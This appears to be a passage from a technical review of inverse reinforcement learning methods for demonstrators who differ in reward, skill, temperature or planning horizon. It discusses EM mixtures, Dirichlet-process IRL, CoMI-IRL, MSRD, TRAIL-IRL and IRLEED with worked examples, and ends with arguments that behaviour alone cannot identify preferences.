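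An EM method from 2020 described a student's situation with 17 discrete features. EM-EDM, which Islam and his colleagues published in 2024, handles more than 140 continuous features. It replaces the refit in each round with energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which learns a policy from recorded data without trying out new actions. This is useful because trying out teaching decisions on real students would raise ethical problems, and nobody has a reliable simulated student.

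Islam used 53 demonstrations. The method predicted the students' choices better than four other ways of learning from demonstrations, including EDM with a single reward. It also outperformed two policies trained with reinforcement learning on 1,819 and 2,716 student records. The result held when he trained on one semester and tested on a later one.

This supports the claim that several reward functions describe the students better than one, since the number of reward functions is the main difference between EDM and EM-EDM. The inferred types may not correspond to distinct motives, because better prediction could also come from differences in knowledge or habit, which the model can only represent as differences in reward. Islam had also selected demonstrations that led to good learning outcomes, so the data contains little information about students who were trying to finish the exercise with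 as little work as possible. The dissertation also reports a successful classroom trial, but it describes the policy used there as a product of EDM, the single-reward method, so the trial isn't evidence for separate types.

### Inferring the number of types

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the need to choose K, the number of groups. It combines Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution over groupings that allows any number of groups.

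The prior assigns people to types one at a time. Each person joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of people already in it, or starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. The method multiplies these probabilities by the likelihood of the person's behaviour under each type's reward. For a new type, it averages this likelihood over all the rewards the type could have.

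Suppose nine commuters are already sorted, seven into the river type and two into the motorway type, and α = 1. A tenth commuter took the motorway on all three recorded trips. The prior probabilities for this commuter are 0.7 for the river type, 0.2 for the motorway type and 0.1 for a new type. The probability of three motorway trips is 0.027 for the river type, 0.729 for the motorway type and 0.25 for a new type, assuming that every motorway share from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a new type. Multiplying each prior by the matching trip probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.10 for the river type, 0.77 for the motorway type and 0.13 for a new type.

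The computer repeats this step many times, removing each person in turn and putting them back into a group, and updates the rewards along the way. This produces many plausible groupings, which an analyst can use to estimate how often two commuters end up together. Arora and colleagues later combined the same prior with maximum-entropy IRL.

Choosing α partly replaces choosing K. With α = 1, the expected number of types before any behaviour is observed is about 5 for 100 people and 7.5 for 1,000. The inferred number of types therefore depends partly on the prior and the size of the data set. Because the prior gives larger types a higher probability of gaining members, it also favours putting a member of a small minority into a large group when that person's record is short.

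The main practical obstacle is computation. Mone and colleagues describe these methods as computationally demanding and seldom used when states and actions are continuous, like a robot's joint angles.

### Grouping by behaviour first

EM and Dirichlet-process methods both group trajectories by which reward would best explain them. CoMI-IRL, a method from Mone and colleagues, first groups trajectories by how similar they look, then fits a reward to each group.

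A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. During training, it processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Training pulls the two resulting points together, pulls segments of the same trajectory towards each other, and pushes different trajectories apart. The method then links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected clusters, without a preset number of clusters. Finally, it runs ordinary single-reward IRL on each cluster separately.

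Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method that learns groups and behaviour together. Ess-InfoGAIL trains a network to produce trajectories that a second network cannot distinguish from the recorded ones. A code from 1 to K selects the kind of behaviour. The method needs K in advance and labels for a small part of the data. The tests used five simulated robots with three or six true kinds of behaviour and 100 demonstrations of each.

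To simulate a wrong K, the researchers gave Ess-InfoGAIL labels for too few kinds of behaviour, or duplicated the labels to suggest too many. The table shows how well the inferred groups matched the true ones, measured by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the groupings are unrelated.

| Robot (true number of kinds) | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
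|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best at the true K on every robot. Some loss at other values of K is unavoidable, since three groups cannot separate six kinds of behaviour. By the usual formula, merging the six kinds neatly into three pairs would score about 0.76, and Ess-InfoGAIL came close to that on Pusher. Splitting each kind neatly in half would score about 0.84, but Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.62 with K = 12, so it also grouped different kinds of behaviour together.

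The inferred rewards improved less than the groups did. Mone and colleagues measured each inferred reward's distance from the true reward using EPIC, which ignores rescaling and potential shaping and ranges from 0 (equivalent) to 1. On Pusher, the best version of CoMI-IRL had a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K and 0.76 with K = 3.

On Hopper, CoMI-IRL grouped everything perfectly but its distance was still 0.56, so correct groups don't guarantee correct rewards. When it used the same kind of reward learner as Ess-InfoGAIL, its distance was 0.72, no better than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.68 to 0.70. CoMI-IRL's advantage on Hopper therefore came from the reward learner it used after the grouping.

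Grouping by behaviour can separate demonstrations that share a preference. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because the arm can reach each target with its elbow up or down. Its score of 0.84 matches a clean split of every goal into two equal halves. Each group's reward penalised the other elbow position, although the true reward depended only on the fingertip. Individually, these rewards were further from the true reward (a distance of 0.71) than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K (0.62). Combining each target's two rewards by taking the higher value at each point reduced the distance to 0.54.

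Mone and colleagues see the finer groups as an advantage because an operator can now choose the elbow position. But these groups can mislead someone who wants to know what demonstrators prefer. For example, two commuters with identical preferences who live on opposite sides of town drive on entirely different roads. A behaviour-first method may put them in separate groups, whereas EM could explain both with one reward. A behaviour-first method may also group together people who take the same road for different reasons.

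Mone and colleagues acknowledge that clusters become harder to find reliably when some kinds of behaviour have many more trajectories than others. They tested the method only with the same number of trajectories of each kind, so their results don't show how well it works when one kind is a small minority.

### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

When a model divides demonstrators into separate types, the types share nothing in the model, even if all the demonstrators are trying to get to work. Several methods instead give each person their own reward function but link these functions.

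In *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf model each demonstrator's reward as a draw from a common distribution, and infer that distribution along with the individual rewards. A person's inferred reward mostly reflects their own behaviour if they have a long record of demonstrations, and is closer to what is typical if their record is short.

One commuter chose the motorway on all three trips. Fitting this record alone gives a motorway share of 100 per cent and an infinite weight. If we instead assume that commuters' personal shares follow a smooth beta distribution with the same mean and spread as in the running example, the estimate for this commuter is 70 per cent. It would reach 86 per cent after ten motorway trips out of ten. The model with two types predicts 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.3 ≈ 82 per cent after three trips. The estimates of 70 and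 82 per cent differ only because the analyst made different assumptions about the population. If there really are two types, a smooth distribution pulls the estimates for members of the smaller group too far towards the middle.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, divide the reward itself. They were partly motivated by earlier work on airline pilots, who flew the same prescribed flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one pilot's trajectory and ignore the others. Their method, MSRD, gives demonstrators who use strategy i the reward

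R_i = R_0 + α_i·S_i

where R_0 is a task reward common to everyone, S_i is a strategy reward, and α_i sets its importance. It assumes that all demonstrators put the task before their personal style and that the analyst knows which strategy each trajectory shows.

Behaviour alone cannot determine this split, because adding any function to R_0 and subtracting it from every α_i·S_i leaves the combined rewards, and so the predicted behaviour, unchanged. MSRD chooses a split by penalising large strategy rewards, which moves as much as possible into the shared part. The result depends on how the penalty is defined. In the running example, the types' weights are 2.20 and −0.85. If the analyst penalises the squared personal weights and counts each type once, the shared weight is the midpoint, 0.67, and commuters appear to share a liking for the motorway. If the analyst instead counts each person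 once, the shared weight is −0.24, because four fifths of the people prefer the river road.

MSRD recovered the task reward well in simulations, where the true reward was known. In one simulation, 20 strategies balanced a pendulum in different ways. MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 when adversarial IRL, the method MSRD builds on, fitted a single reward to all the data. For a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

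The evidence on the pendulum's strategy rewards is weaker. Their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when Chen and colleagues fitted each strategy separately. At the usual 5 per cent level, the difference was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043) and would not have been in a two-sided test.

Chen and colleagues then asked ten graduate students to teach a robot arm table tennis by guiding it by hand. Each student watched video tutorials and recorded three demonstrations each of the forehand and backhand versions of three strokes (push, slice and topspin). The researchers kept only recordings in which the ball came back over the net and the movement resembled the assigned stroke.

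After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. It returned 90 per cent with topspin, its best stroke. The task reward averaged 1.48 for the students' successful returns and 1.28 for copies edited to look like misses.

So MSRD can reproduce several human styles and learn that all of them aim to return the ball. But the study cannot show that MSRD recovers people's preferences, because the students played the strokes they had been told to play, and there was no true reward for comparison.

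MSRD also has trouble with demonstrators who are bad at the task, because what they have in common includes their mistakes. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) addresses this with a method called REPRESENT. It first learns a rough reward and policy from each strategy's demonstrations. Then it adds increasing random noise to the policy, records how quickly performance falls, and fits a smooth curve to the decline. Finally, it fits a shared reward and the strategy rewards to these curves, assuming that behaviour with less noise is better. An extra term in the fit favours differences between strategies.

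On the hopping robot, with two deliberately undertrained strategies, REPRESENT's shared reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, compared with 0.55 for MSRD's. On a simulated running robot, the correlations were 0.93 for REPRESENT and 0.71 for MSRD, and policies trained on REPRESENT's rewards scored about three times as high as the demonstrations.

The shared and personal parts of the reward draw on the same information, so a change that improves one can make the other worse. When Xue and colleagues removed the penalty on strategy rewards, the policy trained on the hopping robot's shared reward improved from 1,692 to 1,785 points, but the policies for the two strategies fell from 1,316 to 1,090 and from 2,893 to 2,269.

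Adding a strategy to the data may also change what the method learns about the others. On the running robot, going from two strategies to three lowered the score for one of the original strategies from 3,930 to 2,279 and the score for the other from 3,861 to 3,221. These are single comparisons, and variation between training runs could account for some of the differences.

Like MSRD, REPRESENT needs labels for the strategies. Its only test on human demonstrations used a simulated kitchen in which the experimenters moved a kettle by keyboard, either pushing its body or holding its handle. The policies trained on the two strategies' rewards barely improved on the demonstrations (for example, −121.9 points compared with −122.9). The policy trained on the shared reward scored higher, at −106.5.

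### Shared values with personal weights

Instead of leaving a penalty to decide what is common, an analyst can specify it in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people agree on what values such as efficiency and sustainability mean in a given setting, and differ only in how much each one matters to them. Person j has the reward

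R_j(s,a) = W_j·R_V(s,a)

where R_V(s,a) lists how well an action serves each value, and W_j contains j's personal weights. This is the linear reward from the start of the subject, with values in place of features, but the method also learns how to measure the values.

It does so in two stages. First, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time, saying which trajectory serves that value better and by how much. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these comparisons. Then, with those rewards fixed, maximum-entropy IRL infers the weight each person gives each value from that person's own trajectories.

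The numerical answers about strength matter because the method adds several values together, and a reward that only ranked trajectories correctly on each value could still give wrong results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if the fit is perfect and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned value of each trajectory differs from the true one only by a constant. If the reward is linear in p known features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to learn it exactly, though they expect practical data sets to need many more.

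The paper's example compares a short route through a congested city centre with a longer highway route. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This person takes the highway, even though it scores worse on efficiency.

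The example also shows that we can learn little about a traveller's weights from one choice. If the two weights add up to 1, everyone whose weight on efficiency is below about 0.73 prefers the highway, so a traveller who takes it could care about efficiency a good deal or not at all. The weights also depend on the units, so saying that someone cares "twice as much" about one value as the other is meaningless until the analyst has fixed the scales of both.

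Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters, who weigh professional caution against saving lives whatever the consequences, and on simulated drivers in a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai. They chose the driving task partly because sustainability, comfort and efficiency are correlated in it. If the fastest routes usually also use the least fuel, many different weights on these three values can explain the same driving.

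The assumption of shared meaning is easy to violate. Two people may value fairness equally, but one may take it to mean an equal division of work and the other balanced give and take. The method would represent their disagreement as a difference in weights. It also rules out negative weights, so it can represent someone who is indifferent to comfort but not someone who likes a rough road.

### When one person's intention changes

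All the methods above assign one reward function to a whole trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets the reward function change from step to step. Some earlier models let it drift smoothly. Others let it switch with a probability that depended only on the current intention, which leaves out the effects of accumulated tiredness or thirst.

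Their model, PRISM, keeps the EM loop but computes a membership probability for every step. A recurrent neural network summarizes the trajectory so far and supplies the prior probability of each intention. The model multiplies that prior by the probability of the recorded action under the intention's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a commuter might switch between the two tastes in the running example, with the network giving the motorway taste a prior probability of 0.8 on Fridays. If the commuter takes the motorway on a Friday, the probability that the trip reflects that taste is 0.8 × 0.9/(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92. On a day when the prior is 0.2, it is about 0.43.

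Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated traveller who heads for a goal and becomes more likely to turn back each time it meets a barrier. PRISM predicted the traveller's behaviour better than a model without memory and recovered the reward for turning back more accurately. But a single reward function fitted to all the data had a smaller error on the reward for reaching the goal (2.06 against PRISM's 2.40), so a pooled reward can describe one intention well while missing the other.

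The main application uses recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. Water was available at one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one for exploring. Its log-likelihood on unseen data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier model with a fixed memory window. PRISM also separated recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, without labels.

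The gain in likelihood may overstate how well the model predicts behavior. In the maze, the network takes the mouse's current action as input when it assigns probabilities to the intentions. If the reported likelihood uses those probabilities, it depends partly on information about the action being predicted.

This would also help explain why no definite number of intentions emerged from the data. On the robot recordings, the log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one intention to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. The researchers reported four because larger numbers produced fragments too brief to name. They chose three for the mice partly because the maze had two obvious goals.

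A change in behaviour does not always mean a change in preference. A mouse that always wants water when it is thirsty and shelter when it is not has one stable reward, provided that the state includes its thirst. If an analyst leaves thirst out of the state, the mouse will appear to have two intentions. Similarly, someone moving a kettle reaches for it, grasps it and carries it to achieve a single goal, but PRISM gives each phase its own reward.

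## Telling different preferences from different skill

Methods that sort people by reward can also split a group whose members all want the same thing. Suppose every commuter prefers the motorway (A) to the river road (B). Half of them take the motorway on 90 per cent of trips. The other half are new to the area, often miss the slip road, and take the motorway on 60 per cent. The pooled share is 75 per cent, which at λ = 1 gives a weight of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the analyst removes the noisier half and refits, the share rises to 90 per cent and the weight doubles to ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

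This deletion removed no preference, because both halves preferred the same road. It changed only the scale of the fitted weights. Each fitted weight is the ratio w/λ, and the remaining commuters have a lower temperature λ, so the weights are larger in magnitude. A planner that picks the best road sends everyone along the motorway both before and after the deletion. The scale matters if the planner adds a number from another source. For example, with a fixed penalty of 1.5 for motorway noise near a school, the planner would choose the river road before the deletion and the motorway after it.

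Fitting two reward types would not reveal the mistake. With enough trips per commuter, the EM method would separate the two halves and estimate weights of 2.20 and 0.41. These weights would fit the data perfectly, but the newcomers would wrongly appear to have a weaker taste for the motorway.

A second kind of choice makes the difference easier to test. Suppose the commuters also choose between a toll bridge and a free one, and the consistent half takes the free bridge 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.39. If the newcomers differ only in temperature, all their weights are smaller by the same factor, which is 2.20/0.41 ≈ 5.4 based on the road choices. They should then take the free bridge about 56 per cent of the time. If they also take it 80 per cent of the time, one temperature per person cannot explain both choices. If they take it 40 per cent of the time, their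 preference is different, because a higher temperature moves choices towards an even split but never past it.

### Crossing rewards with temperatures

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a mixture model for unlabeled trajectories. The model pairs each of K reward functions with each of H temperatures, so each trajectory comes from one of K × H combinations. With two rewards and three temperatures there are six combinations, but the analyst estimates only two sets of reward weights, three temperatures, and the share ω_kh of trajectories in each combination.

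For each combination of reward r_k and temperature λ_h, the model solves the maximum-entropy recursion for V and Q, also called the soft Bellman equation. The equation has exactly one solution, which gives the probability of every action and therefore of every trajectory. The EM loop then works as before, with a membership probability for each combination. It estimates each reward from all the trajectories assigned to that reward, whatever their temperature, and each temperature from all the trajectories assigned to that temperature, whatever their reward.

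Doubling a reward and its temperature together leaves behaviour unchanged, so a rule is needed to separate them. Zhu and colleagues centre the rewards so that they average zero across the available actions in each state, and rescale each reward function to have a weighted mean square of 1. Centring also rules out potential shaping. In the two-road example, the reward must then be +1 for the motorway and −1 for the river road, or the reverse. Both halves of the commuters get +1 for the motorway and −1 for the river road, but one half has a temperature of 0.91 and the other 4.93.

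This rule counts every difference in how strongly people hold their preferences overall as a difference in temperature. Someone who cares less about everything is described as having ordinary preferences but choosing more randomly. Choice data cannot correct this, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the shares. The theorem has several conditions:

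- The analyst knows the features, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.
- The rewards all differ, the temperatures all differ, and every combination of the two occurs in the population.
- Each trajectory has one reward and one temperature from start to finish.

The proof begins with an infinitely long trajectory, where the policy can be read from the action frequencies. Each policy corresponds to only one normalised reward and one temperature, and each type's share is the proportion of trajectories that follow its policy. For finite trajectories, 2KH|S| − 1 steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states. The two halves of the commuters share one reward, have different temperatures and always choose in the same state, so by this formula three trips each are enough. This agrees with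 the earlier finding that two trips per person are too few to separate two types, but three can be enough.

Because each policy matches only one pair of reward function and temperature, extra reward functions cannot replace the missing temperatures. Two pairs with the same reward function but different temperatures produce two policies, and a mixture with a single common temperature can include at most one of them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, if the trajectories are long enough, no common-temperature mixture with K × H components can reproduce a crossed mixture with two or more temperatures.

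However, the result depends on the normalisation. If the weights can have any size, an ordinary mixture can reproduce the crossed mixture exactly by dividing each reward by its temperature. This requires K × H reward types, each of which counts as a different preference. TRAIL-IRL has fewer parameters and describes the differences more usefully, but the ordinary mixture can represent every behaviour that TRAIL-IRL can.

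The simulations used a grid of 80 squares with nine possible moves. When trajectories had only ten steps, collecting more of them improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped assign each trajectory to the right combination. Longer trajectories improved both. In all four populations that Zhu and colleagues tried, the crossed mixture predicted new trajectories better than a common-temperature mixture with the same number of components and the same normalisation.

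With two rewards, two temperatures and 1,000-step trajectories, TRAIL-IRL's median gain in log-likelihood over the competing model was only about 0.002 per action, but this was enough to make a whole trajectory about nine times as probable. The competing model's rewards were also held at a fixed size, so the result does not show that TRAIL-IRL would beat a mixture with unrestricted weights. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters, selected the correct K and H in 90 to 100 per cent of runs.

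### What temperature meant for storks

Zhu and colleagues applied the model to real data from birds rather than people, using 140 autumn trajectories from 79 white storks that carried GPS tags. They divided the migration corridor through western Europe and Africa into 7,893 squares, each 20 kilometres wide, and recorded each day's movement as one of eight directions or as staying put. The version with the best BIC had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). The table shows how many trajectories the model assigned to each combination of reward and temperature.

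| Reward class | Low temperature | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight to the southwest | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Southwest with more stopping | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Staying in the north | 7 | 44 | 15 |
| Flight further south | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Birds in the first class averaged 0.17 years old, so most were on their first migration, while those that stayed in the north averaged 2.4 years. Other researchers have found that adult storks outcompete young ones for food at landfills, which would make staying easier for older birds. If so, part of the inferred difference in preference is actually a difference in the birds' ability to get food.

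The evidence for several temperatures is stronger than the evidence for four distinct preferences. With three temperatures, the BIC scores for three and four rewards were nearly tied, differing by less than 2 points. The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse than the chosen model. Zhu and colleagues tried single-temperature models with only up to five rewards, whereas the chosen model has twelve combinations of reward and temperature. However, the single-temperature scores were already getting worse beyond three rewards.

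The identification theorem's guarantee does not cover these data. For a model of this size, the theorem's sufficient record length is 189,431 daily steps, but the storks' records average 74. The theorem also requires all twelve combinations to occur, and three were practically empty. In addition, Zhu and colleagues had to estimate the transition probabilities from the same tracks.

Most of the young birds had the lowest temperature, so a high temperature did not mean inexperience either. Birds with higher temperatures flew less directly but tended to be further ahead of the others. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which the leading storks searched for rising air and the followers used the leaders' movements to find it. Irregular movement may therefore have been useful exploration. A commuter who tries out new roads would look equally noisy, so an analyst who removed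 high-temperature demonstrators as unskilled would remove that commuter too.

### Known demonstrators with personal errors

Analysts often know who recorded each trajectory. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) use this information to estimate two kinds of error for each person. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the reward weights w* + ε_i, where w* is the true reward that everyone is trying to pursue and ε_i is the person's bias. It also gives each demonstrator a precision β_i, an inverse temperature. Unlike Noothigattu and colleagues' model of like-minded teachers, IRLEED allows random choices and estimates each person's deviation.

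Each round of fitting measures the gap between each person's observed feature expectations and the model's predictions. It then adjusts the bias ε_i to close that person's gap, and adjusts the shared weights w* using everyone's gaps, each multiplied by that person's precision. A person's precision rises if they collected more reward, by their own estimated weights, than the model predicted, and falls if they collected less. Erratic demonstrators therefore lose influence over the shared reward without being removed from the data.

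The recorded behaviour determines only the product β_i(w* + ε_i), which many combinations can produce. For the commuters who take the motorway on 90 and 60 per cent of trips, the products are 2.20 and 0.41. The difference could be one of skill, with everyone having the same weights and the first half being 5.4 times as precise. It could also be one of taste, with everyone having a precision of 1 and a shared weight of 1.30, and personal deviations of +0.90 for the first half and −0.90 for the second.

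Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, and that the likelihood also allows a shared reward of zero with a completely different personal reward for everyone. They therefore penalise large deviations from the shared reward. In this example the penalty selects the explanation based on skill, and would do so even if the second half really did care less about the motorway.

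Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED in a grid world, varying the bias and randomness of five simulated demonstrators across 121 settings. On average, its policies performed 30.3 per cent better than those from maximum-entropy IRL with one reward. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were biased but consistent, so estimating temperatures alone would have missed much of it.

Researchers tested IRLEED on two Atari games, first with a simulated expert's demonstrations and then with recordings of skilled human players added. In Space Invaders, adding the recordings raised IRLEED's average score from 768 to 910, while the score of IQ, the single-reward method that IRLEED builds on, stayed at about 755. In Qbert, IRLEED's average score rose from 8,049 to 9,336 and IQ's from 8,092 to 8,182.

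These results are weak evidence about human skill, because the human recordings came from browser screenshots with different colours and a different sampling rate. All the methods did poorly when given only those recordings. IRLEED may have learned to discount a mismatch between recordings rather than the players' mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid world, and they offer no guarantee that it is better than the pooled reward.

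### Short-sighted demonstrators

A difference in patience can also look like a difference in taste. In the earlier example, a shopper chooses between boots that cost 100 euros and last two winters and boots that cost 60 euros and last one. If an analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, two cheap pairs cost 114 euros in today's terms, so a careful shopper who keeps choosing them appears to value something about them at 14 euros or more. If her real discount factor is 0.5, the two pairs cost her only 90 euros in today's terms, and impatience alone can explain her choice.

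Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study demonstrators who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. They show that a wrong assumption about the discount factors can leave either no reward that reproduces everyone's behaviour, which at least exposes the error, or exactly one, which may be wrong.

The outcome depends partly on the number of demonstrators. Each new demonstrator adds an equation for every state-action pair but only one unknown for every state, so a wrong set of discount factors is less likely to fit the behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested this on three small simulated tasks, including a choice between a small reward nearby and a larger one far away. They tried discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three demonstrators, only the true factors allowed any reward function to fit. With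 two demonstrators in the simplest task, every set of factors they tried left one reward function that fitted perfectly, and about 40 per cent of these functions transferred badly to new tasks.

The result that Rawat and Rust cite is therefore encouraging evidence from three artificial tasks, and it used the demonstrators' exact policies. With a finite number of trajectories, the predictions need to match only approximately, so more combinations fit. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. The order would be enough to show who was more short-sighted if everyone had the same reward. Yao and colleagues leave the case where both rewards and horizons vary to future work.

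### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

The methods so far assume a particular process behind people's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids this assumption by having the analyst limit how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible reward. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward function under which their shortfall stays within their limit. It then intersects these sets, leaving only the reward functions compatible with everyone's limit.

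In the commuter example, suppose the scores of the two roads are non-negative and add up to 1. For the commuter who takes the motorway on 90 per cent of trips, a limit of 0.1 keeps every reward that scores the motorway at 0.44 or more. For the commuter who takes it on 60 per cent of trips, a limit of 0.4 keeps every reward that scores it at 0.17 or more. The rewards that meet both limits are those that score the motorway at 0.44 or more, so deleting the noisier commuter leaves this set unchanged, whereas the same deletion doubled the maximum-entropy weight.

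That stability depends on the limits. If the analyst wrongly gives the noisier commuter a limit of 0.1 too, only motorway scores between 0.44 and 0.625 remain. The analyst is then treating the commuter's missed turnings as evidence that the two roads are nearly equally good.

Genuine disagreement has a similar effect. If one person always takes the motorway, another always takes the river road, and the analyst treats both as perfect, only rewards that score the two roads equally remain. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty, and the analyst gets no warning that the demonstrators want different things.

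If we assume that the demonstrators share a goal, adding another demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. The paper proves two results about how close this set comes to the rewards under which the true best policy is optimal. The first guarantees a small error if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best policy. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. This can happen when each person is good at a different part of the task.

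An experiment illustrates the second result. Simulated travellers crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one shortcut. The researchers measured how far the best policy under the inferred reward fell short of optimal. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL improved little because most of the pooled data about any given shortcut came from travellers who didn't know it.

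The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The fitted model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy version.

In both experiments, all the demonstrators had the same goal by design. In practice, the analyst must also know the limits. When they are unknown, the paper suggests tuning them, starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This works only if the analyst has a measure of good performance, and choosing one means deciding what the demonstrators were trying to do.

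### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods restrict either how people choose or how much their rewards can differ. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such restriction is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

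A commuter who always takes the motorway may like it and choose well, hate it and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preference and drive there from habit. All three explanations fit every trip. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments helps with some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not with this one, because a sufficiently odd planner can fit those observations too.

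Acting on the wrong explanation can lose a lot of reward. Under the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, any policy's total falls in either the upper or the lower half of that range. If it falls in the upper half, reversing the sign of the reward puts it in the lower half. So every policy has a loss of at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour.

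Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their proof that this does not help has two steps:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the policy with a short additional program. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
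2. Given the policy, another short program produces a degenerate pair, such as a reward of zero and a planner that always follows this policy. The degenerate pair is therefore hardly more complex than the policy.

Degenerate explanations are among the simplest. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes all behaviour perfect by definition. A reasonable reward and its exact opposite are also about equally simple, because a program only needs to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. These results hold for any programming language that expresses the basic operations briefly, though a contrived language could give the true explanation an unusually short code.

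Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a realistic explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price that person will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation would still not distinguish a reward from its opposite.

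One objection is that the same argument would imply that nobody can discover laws of nature, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and by the argument's reasoning, a "law" that merely reproduced the whole history would be about as simple as the real ones. A different measure of simplicity might favour explanations that separate into useful parts. But we would still have to assume that measure, since we can't get it from the observations, so the objection weakens the claim about Occam's razor more than the claim that behaviour alone is insufficient.

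*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, shows that the problem also arises among ordinary explanations. It re-examines research by Evans and colleagues on simulated people choosing where to eat, some of whom plan to go to a vegetarian café but give in when they pass a doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues considered only six planners, all fairly sensible, and inferred preferences with some success. Even so, one of their conclusions was that either a person's choices were very noisy or the person failed to foresee such temptations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward that hardly varies between restaurants also makes choices look very noisy. The same difficulty arises with the commuters who take the motorway on 60 per cent of trips.

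### What assumptions and other data cost

Mindermann and Armstrong hope that preferences can still be inferred from enough data and a few normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

TRAIL-IRL rules out the opposite reward with a simple assumption, that the temperature is positive. Without that assumption, the opposite reward and a negative temperature would explain a person's behavior equally well. The assumption is plausible, since few people consistently pursue what they hate. The softmax rule that comes with it is less safe, because under that rule systematic errors get interpreted as preferences.

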